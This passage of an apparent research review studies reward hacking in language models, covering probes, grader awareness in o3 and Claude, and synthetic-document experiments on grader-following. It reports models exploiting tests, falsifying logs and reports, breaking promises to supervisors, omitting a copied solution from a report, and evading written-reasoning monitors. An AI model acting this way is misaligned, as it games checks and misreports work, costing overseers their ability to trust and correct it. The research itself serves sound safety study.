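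An honest programmer who reviewed the same solutions could also do well on the probe, because they would recognise the always-equal object and explain why it fools the tests. The score shows that the model could give such an explanation when asked, but not whether the knowledge was active when the model solved problems honestly. The drop under random reward is also ambiguous, because training on noise may have made the model worse at answering questions in general.

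Another possible explanation for the fast return of hacking is that the model still cheated in 3% of its answers after honest training, so reinforcement learning had plenty of examples to reward as soon as the exploits worked again. The study's one relevant result compares checkpoints from before hacking took hold, all with hack rates below 5%. Those with a high probe score averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. Knowledge, as measured by the probe, therefore predicted later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could, though this comes from observing checkpoints, not from an experiment that changed the score alone.

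The researchers also note that they studied only coding with automatic tests and a small set of exploits they already knew about, and that the experiments that changed the reward used just one model. They add that their results do not show that a model's knowledge of which environments are exploitable is the only cause of hacking.

A good result from the cross-environment check can soon go out of date. At the end of honest training, about 49% of answers fully passed both test suites and 3% were hacks. Hacks therefore made up at most about 6% of the rewarded answers, close to the worked example's 5% threshold for "common". If the hack rate had fallen slightly further, the check would have flagged nothing, even though hacking could return in 22 steps. Engineers would need to repeat the check whenever the training environments change.

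### Reasoning about graders in o3

A policy can learn to recognise exploitable environments only if it learns something about how they are scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a related behaviour, metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The term comes from games, where it means using outside knowledge to decide what to do in the game. A model that speculates about hidden tests is metagaming, even if it guesses wrong or goes on to behave well.

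One study examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. It used a language model to monitor o3's written reasoning and found that metagaming became more common on alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The share of alignment test samples in which o3 described the task as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though these tests were not part of its training. On the engineering tasks, the share of samples with that description stayed at zero.

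In one scenario, where the model had a reason to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also became more likely to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there. That search is close to the first step of a conditional policy, which must detect how it will be scored before selecting whether to cheat.

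Another scenario suggests that the habit depends on what the model stands to gain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model's references to being evaluated increased over training. These references did not increase when the researchers instead said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which gave the model no reason to hide its ability.

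Metagaming did not lead directly to cheating, though. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in o3's training environments over the same period. In the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many scenarios, but metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. The results show that reinforcement learning can increase reasoning about graders, but they do not show that it had made o3 a conditional policy.

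Safety training reduced metagaming only slightly in a coding task that was impossible to complete, from 62.1% to 58.3% in the released model. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned behaviour, including falsifying the log, fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not yet know whether the model began to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning.

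A monitor could also miss reasoning that the model writes out. As training went on, o3 used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often for whatever it thought was judging it, and the researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts. A list of suspicious words drawn up early in training could therefore become less useful later. This is a reason to look at activations, where a change of vocabulary should matter less.

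### Grader awareness in Claude

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5 as further evidence. They say the model "increasingly tracks whether its environment can be exploited for reward", and that this can affect its behaviour. Anthropic's claim in the system card is narrower. Anthropic measured whether the model's activations contained signs of awareness that something would grade its work, and compared environments with a higher and a lower risk that the model could exploit its grader.

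Anthropic first sorted coding environments into these two groups by their prompts and objectives. The exploitation it had in mind was of graders that are themselves language models. It then looked for awareness that the model had not put into words:

1. Pick 50 random words or word pieces from the model's side of an episode.
2. Use a natural language autoencoder, a network that translates activations into short descriptions in English, to describe the activations at each point.
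3. Have a language model judge whether any description mentions a grader.
4. Have Claude check those cases in context and decide whether the awareness was nominal or exploitative.

Nominal awareness means only that the model represents that a grader exists. Awareness is exploitative if the model also appears to consider how the grader will interpret its actions. Both were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost exclusively there. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports hidden awareness in about 24% of training episodes in these environments and exploitative awareness in 6%. Højmark and colleagues cite a rate of about 5% across sampled training episodes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

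Awareness also rose during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes. One coding agent found the finished solution in a project's history and used it. Its written reasoning described this as ordinary engineering and its final report did not mention the solution, but the description of its activations referred to reasoning that had to look like good practice.

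Anthropic tested whether grader awareness affected behaviour by suppressing it in high-risk environments. To do this, it used the difference between the model's activations on a short prompt about writing code and its activations on prompts that added a grader. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests the graders had been rewarding these habits. Most of the change was in presentation, and the content of the solutions stayed largely the same. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

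This is probably the closest evidence from a leading commercial model that a mechanism can be common in exploitable environments and rare in safer ones. The cross-environment check would flag exploitative awareness because it shows this pattern. But the two groups were not paired versions of the same tasks, and the low-risk group was not necessarily secure. The model may have responded to prompts typical of tasks with a language model grader, without working out whether that grader could be fooled.

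Anthropic's other results could also have harmless explanations. When it edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the presentation habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also have influenced the habits. Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can invent content. A second method, based on differences between prompts, supported the findings, but sparse autoencoders failed to measure grader awareness. The analysis also used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one released.

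Anthropic has since published two more cards, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Neither card's summary mentions grader awareness, although the September card has a section on awareness that the model states openly. The July summary calls Opus 5 Anthropic's most aligned model so far on an automated audit. The September summary describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If so, engineers would have even more reason not to rely on written reasoning to identify a conditional policy.

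### Mixing secure environments into training

If exploitable environments teach a policy to cheat, adding secure ones to the training set might help, depending on what the policy learns from the mixture. It could learn that cheating is a bad strategy or how to tell which environments allow it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained on exploitable coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Misalignment increased at around the point where successful hacks passed 2% of episodes. It did not increase in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised hacking, which shows that discouraging exploits can prevent wider harm. But the penalty applied throughout that run, so the policy had nothing to gain from distinguishing between environments, whereas a mixture of secure and exploitable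 environments can reward a policy for telling them apart.

The incentive is easy to calculate, although no published source appears to do so. Let $s$ be the share of training environments that are secure, $e$ the exploit's success rate in the others, and $h$ the success rate of honest work in both. If half of the environments are secure, the exploit always works where it can, and honest work succeeds 40% of the time, three policies would earn these average rewards:

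| Policy | Average reward | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Always exploits | $(1-s)e$ | 0.50 |
| Always does the task | $h$ | 0.40 |
| Recognises every environment and chooses accordingly | $(1-s)e + sh$ | 0.70 |

The conditional policy does best, and recognition doesn't have to be perfect to pay. If the policy judges each kind of environment correctly with probability $c$, its average reward is

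$$(1-s)\,[\,ce + (1-c)h\,] + s\,c\,h$$

In the example, this equals $0.2 + 0.5c$. When $c$ exceeds 0.6, the policy earns more reward than one that always exploits, and its reward keeps rising as recognition improves. Reinforcement learning would then favour a policy that looks honest in secure environments and cheats in the rest.

If the policy cannot see which environments are secure, it cannot make this distinction, so it has to use one strategy for both. Honest work then earns more than the exploit when

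$$s > 1 - \frac{h}{e}$$

With the same numbers, more than 60% of the environments would have to be secure to make cheating unprofitable. On difficult tasks, where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the share would have to exceed 95%. A modest number of secure environments might therefore discourage cheating on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

Mixing secure and exploitable environments that the policy cannot tell apart may still fail if the policy can do the task and include the exploit in the same answer, as models often did in the LeetCode benchmark. Such an answer earns reward in both kinds of environment, through the honest solution in the secure ones and the exploit in the others, so training does not discourage the exploit. Engineers would have to penalise the attempt itself, which they can do only for exploits they can recognise.

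Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether such a mixture teaches recognition. Anthropic's results are consistent with the idea, since its model was trained on both high-risk and low-risk environments and grader awareness grew mainly in the high-risk ones. But a controlled test would also need a second model trained without the low-risk environments, to see whether it developed the same difference in grader awareness.

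Engineers could run a small version of that test by training one copy of a model on exploitable tasks only, a second on a mixture with visible patches and a third on a mixture with invisible ones. They would then measure each copy's recognition gap on new pairs of tasks with visible patches. If mixing teaches recognition, the second copy should have the largest gap. The new pairs should include both familiar and unfamiliar clues, because a policy that has only memorised a folder name would show a gap only on the familiar ones.

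Whatever the result, the secure environments used for the check should stay out of training. If they contained an unlisted exploit, training on them could spread its use through the reference set, much as hacking in the PRIME experiments moved to the one exploit left open. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that training directly against a detector may teach a model to avoid detection, so using the check's flags as a penalty might produce a policy that hides its exploits better.

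## Separating what the policy believes from what the environment allows

A conditional policy responds to what it believes about whether an exploit works in the environment, and that belief can be wrong. Here, a policy "believes" that an environment is exploitable if its activations carry information to that effect and the information influences what it does.

It is easy to make a policy wrong about whether an exploit is available. If engineers harden the verifier in one of EleutherAI's djinn problems but leave the hint about the flaw in the prompt, the policy may try an exploit that no longer works. If the flaw is in a file that the policy never opens, it may do the task honestly even though an exploit would have earned reward. Højmark and colleagues asked a late training checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number, and included in the prompt a stray-looking block of metadata about a fake grader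 that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

### Four combinations of belief and fact

An environment can be exploitable or secure, and the policy can believe either. The three kinds of policy would act as follows:

| Environment | Policy's belief | Fixed habit | Conditional policy | Honest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | Exploitable | Exploits and earns reward | Exploits and earns reward | Does the task |
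| Exploitable | Secure | Exploits and earns reward | Does the task | Does the task |
| Secure | Exploitable | Exploits and fails | Exploits and fails | Does the task |
| Secure | Secure | Exploits and fails | Does the task | Does the task |

A conditional policy that has overlooked a flaw looks honest even in an exploitable environment. Its exploit rate there understates how often it would cheat if it knew about the flaw.

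The ordinary check compares the original and patched versions of a task, so for any one task it covers only two of the four combinations of whether the policy believes the exploit works and whether it actually does. If the patch is visible and the policy judges both versions correctly, belief and fact change together, so engineers cannot tell whether the policy responded to its belief about the exploit or to something else the patch changed. If the patch is invisible, only the fact changes, and the check discards the policy's failed attempts at the exploit.

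Neither version shows what the policy would do on the same task, with the flaw still there, if it believed the flaw was gone. In the 1,000-task example, this case is never observed for the 520 tasks that the conditional policy exploited. The policy may have overlooked the flaws in some of the other 480 tasks, which would make them examples of this case, but those tasks may also differ in difficulty or subject. To test this case properly, engineers have to change the policy's belief without changing the environment.

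### Opposite documents for two copies of a model

The closest published experiment changes a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards, rather than its beliefs about exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the OpenAI and Apollo Research study, measures how far the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

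The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all present a false claim as true. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict these documents, much as in pre-training. If this works, the model treats the claim as true even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy trained on documents describing an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents covered only what each party prefers and never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the copies might then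 have imitated that model.

Both copies then did the same coding tasks. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the opposing party, $f$ a feature of the code and $\neg f$ its alternative. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often $f$ appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers $\neg f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero. A positive gap means the grader's preference has more influence than the other party's.

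When averaging over several features, the researchers replaced each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, a rise from 98% to about 98.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. Without this conversion, a feature that already appears in nearly every answer could hardly contribute to the gap.

The researchers added the opposing party because their first design failed. In that design, the documents described only one party's preference, and the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU law favouring list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a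 model that wants to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

### Grader-following in o3 and in trained reward hackers

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning before safety training. They used three matters of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose during training against all three. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any party it read about.

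These results come from a single training run. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on ordinary multi-step programming exercises the estimated probability that the gap had grown at all was only 60–81%, depending on the opponent. The documents' claims also appeared more often in later checkpoints' reasoning, which could have inflated their gaps. The rise remained when the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, but on ten of the 14 evaluations this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers.

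The researchers then tested something more serious than style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, and it cannot complete the coding task without that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other copy's reversed the two. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

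| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second evaluation, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. The documents described dilemmas similar to the promise test, so the copies may have recalled them more readily in that test than they would in unrelated work. Even so, this is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty on these tests depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

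Redwood Research supplied an independent test of the method. It had trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests as the only supervision, and both had learned to edit the test files. On list comprehensions, the grader gap averaged over the three opponents was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward hacker, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. Because the documents never mentioned editing tests, the larger gaps suggest that the hackers had learned to care about graders in general, as well as how to edit tests.

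In a third validation, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the leadership and one users, and checked whether the method could identify each one. It succeeded for the first two. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, although less than the original model did. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original already favoured the grader. The size of a single gap is therefore less reliable than a change between two versions of a model.

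### Why a statement in the prompt is weaker evidence

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may treat the conflict between the grader and the user as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 considers whether the stated preference is a "trap". If the model then sides with the user, it may be honest, or it may be seeking approval from a different grader.

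Højmark and colleagues also tried this version. It worked when they instructed a model to favour a particular party, so the set-up can detect a strong preference. It did not reproduce the rise during o3's training, and in some versions the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. The results also depended on small prompt details. When the researchers stated the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5 had grader gaps of 19 and 40 points against its two opponents. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden "subtle bug" task changed the gaps to −9 and −5.

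The researchers expected o3's reward-seeking to rise, so they count the prompt method's failure to show a rise against that method. The disagreement over o3 therefore doesn't prove by itself that the result from the documents is correct. The swings in GPT-5.5's results are better evidence against the prompt method, because a one-line hint should not reverse a model's underlying preference.

After fine-tuning, a model can answer direct questions about the documents correctly and still not use the information in a task. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the beliefs were fake and found one, but this search only catches doubts that the model writes down. In the discussion of the online post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which could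 notice that the claims don't fit with their other knowledge.

### From beliefs about rewards to beliefs about exploits

The experiment changes what a model believes the grader rewards, but the cross-environment check requires changing whether the model believes an exploit will work. A model may correctly believe that its grader rewards code that passes the tests and still be wrong about whether an always-equal object would pass them.

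The experiment also measures behaviour, not mechanisms. The late o3 checkpoint's 78-point gap could come from two different computations, one for honest work and one for cheating, or from a single routine that works out what the grader rewards and then does it. In the second case, a detector that groups episodes by that routine would find no mismatch, however much the behaviour changed.

Combining the experiment with a comparison of mechanisms could address both gaps. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the design here is only a proposal:

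1. Choose a listed exploit, such as the always-equal object, and invent two testing tools, Larch and Rowan.
2. Train one copy of the policy on documents in which Larch accepts the exploit and Rowan rejects it. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two tools.
3. Give both copies the same tasks. Each prompt names either Larch or Rowan, and everything else stays the same.
4. Score every output with both an exploitable and a secure verifier, without showing the policy the result.
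5. Group all the episodes by mechanism, including the failed ones, and compare the groups across beliefs and verifiers.

Opposing the two tools, like opposing the grader and the users, ensures that both copies' training documents mention the exploit equally often, so a difference between the copies can't come from one having more information about it. The documents should describe the tools and not how AI models behave. In earlier work on reward hacking, Anthropic trained models on fictional accounts of a Claude that either often hacks or never does. Those documents contained no demonstrations, but they described the model's own conduct, which could affect its behaviour without changing its beliefs about any verifier.

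Let $u_1(L)$ be the share of episodes in which the first copy tries the exploit when the prompt names Larch, and define the other rates in the same way. The effect of belief on attempts is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(u_1(L) - u_1(R)\big) + \big(u_2(R) - u_2(L)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the first copy tries the exploit on 55% of Larch tasks and 5% of Rowan tasks, and the second copy on 51% of Rowan tasks and 7% of Larch tasks. Then $b$ is 0.47. If both copies exploited Larch tasks more often for an unrelated reason, the two terms would cancel. A policy with a fixed habit and an honest policy should both have a $b$ near zero, but the habitual policy would try the exploit often and the honest one almost never.

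With the numbers from the 1,000-task example, a conditional policy would fill all four combinations with these rewarded episodes:

| Policy's belief | Exploitable verifier | Secure verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | Exploit 520, method A 200, method B 80 | Method A 200, method B 80 |
| Secure | Method A 300, method B 120 | Method A 300, method B 120 |

Under the exploitable verifier, the distance between the two beliefs is 0.65, with the task and scoring unchanged. Under the secure verifier, the distance is zero, even though the policy tried the exploit 520 times when it believed the environment was exploitable. The last step therefore has to include failed attempts.

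### Results that would count against the check

The most damaging result would be a large $b$ with almost no measured difference in mechanism. Suppose the copies use the always-equal object on 520 tasks under one belief and none under the other, and the exploitable verifier rewards every attempt. If the detector then reports a distance no larger than it finds between random halves of the same data, it must be grouping exploits with honest work. The engineers would know this because they could see the exploit in the code. One such failure would discredit only that detector, but if every available detector failed in the same way across several policies, the check would have little practical value against conditional policies.

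Finding a mismatch in an honest policy would also count against the check. Engineers could train a control policy on secure environments only, give it the same documents, and confirm that it does not use the exploit under either belief. If the detector finds a large difference between its Larch and Rowan episodes, and the difference reverses direction between the two copies, the detector is responding to the belief. In the ordinary check, such a detector could flag a policy that noticed a flaw but still did the task honestly. Engineers can run a similar test on the conditional policy by comparing its honest solutions to the same tasks under the two beliefs.

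A $b$ near zero would be much less informative. The policy might have a fixed habit, it might be honest, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues say that on a new model they could not tell a true absence of reward-seeking from a badly tuned set of documents. Asking the model directly about its beliefs helps only partly. When the documents set EU law against OpenAI's leadership, the model trained to please the leadership recalled the law's preference only 27% of the time, but did so every time after training on the law's documents alone. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect the model from the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

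The documents might also change which exploit the policy uses. After fine-tuning, Redwood's gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of episodes, no more than the original model. It still passed an impossible test 39% of the time, versus 16% for the original, by writing code that treated that test's input as a special case. Engineers should therefore run the unmodified policy on the same tasks and compare its exploits with those of the two copies. If the exploits differ, the experiment has tested the check on a policy that cheats differently from the one they want to examine.
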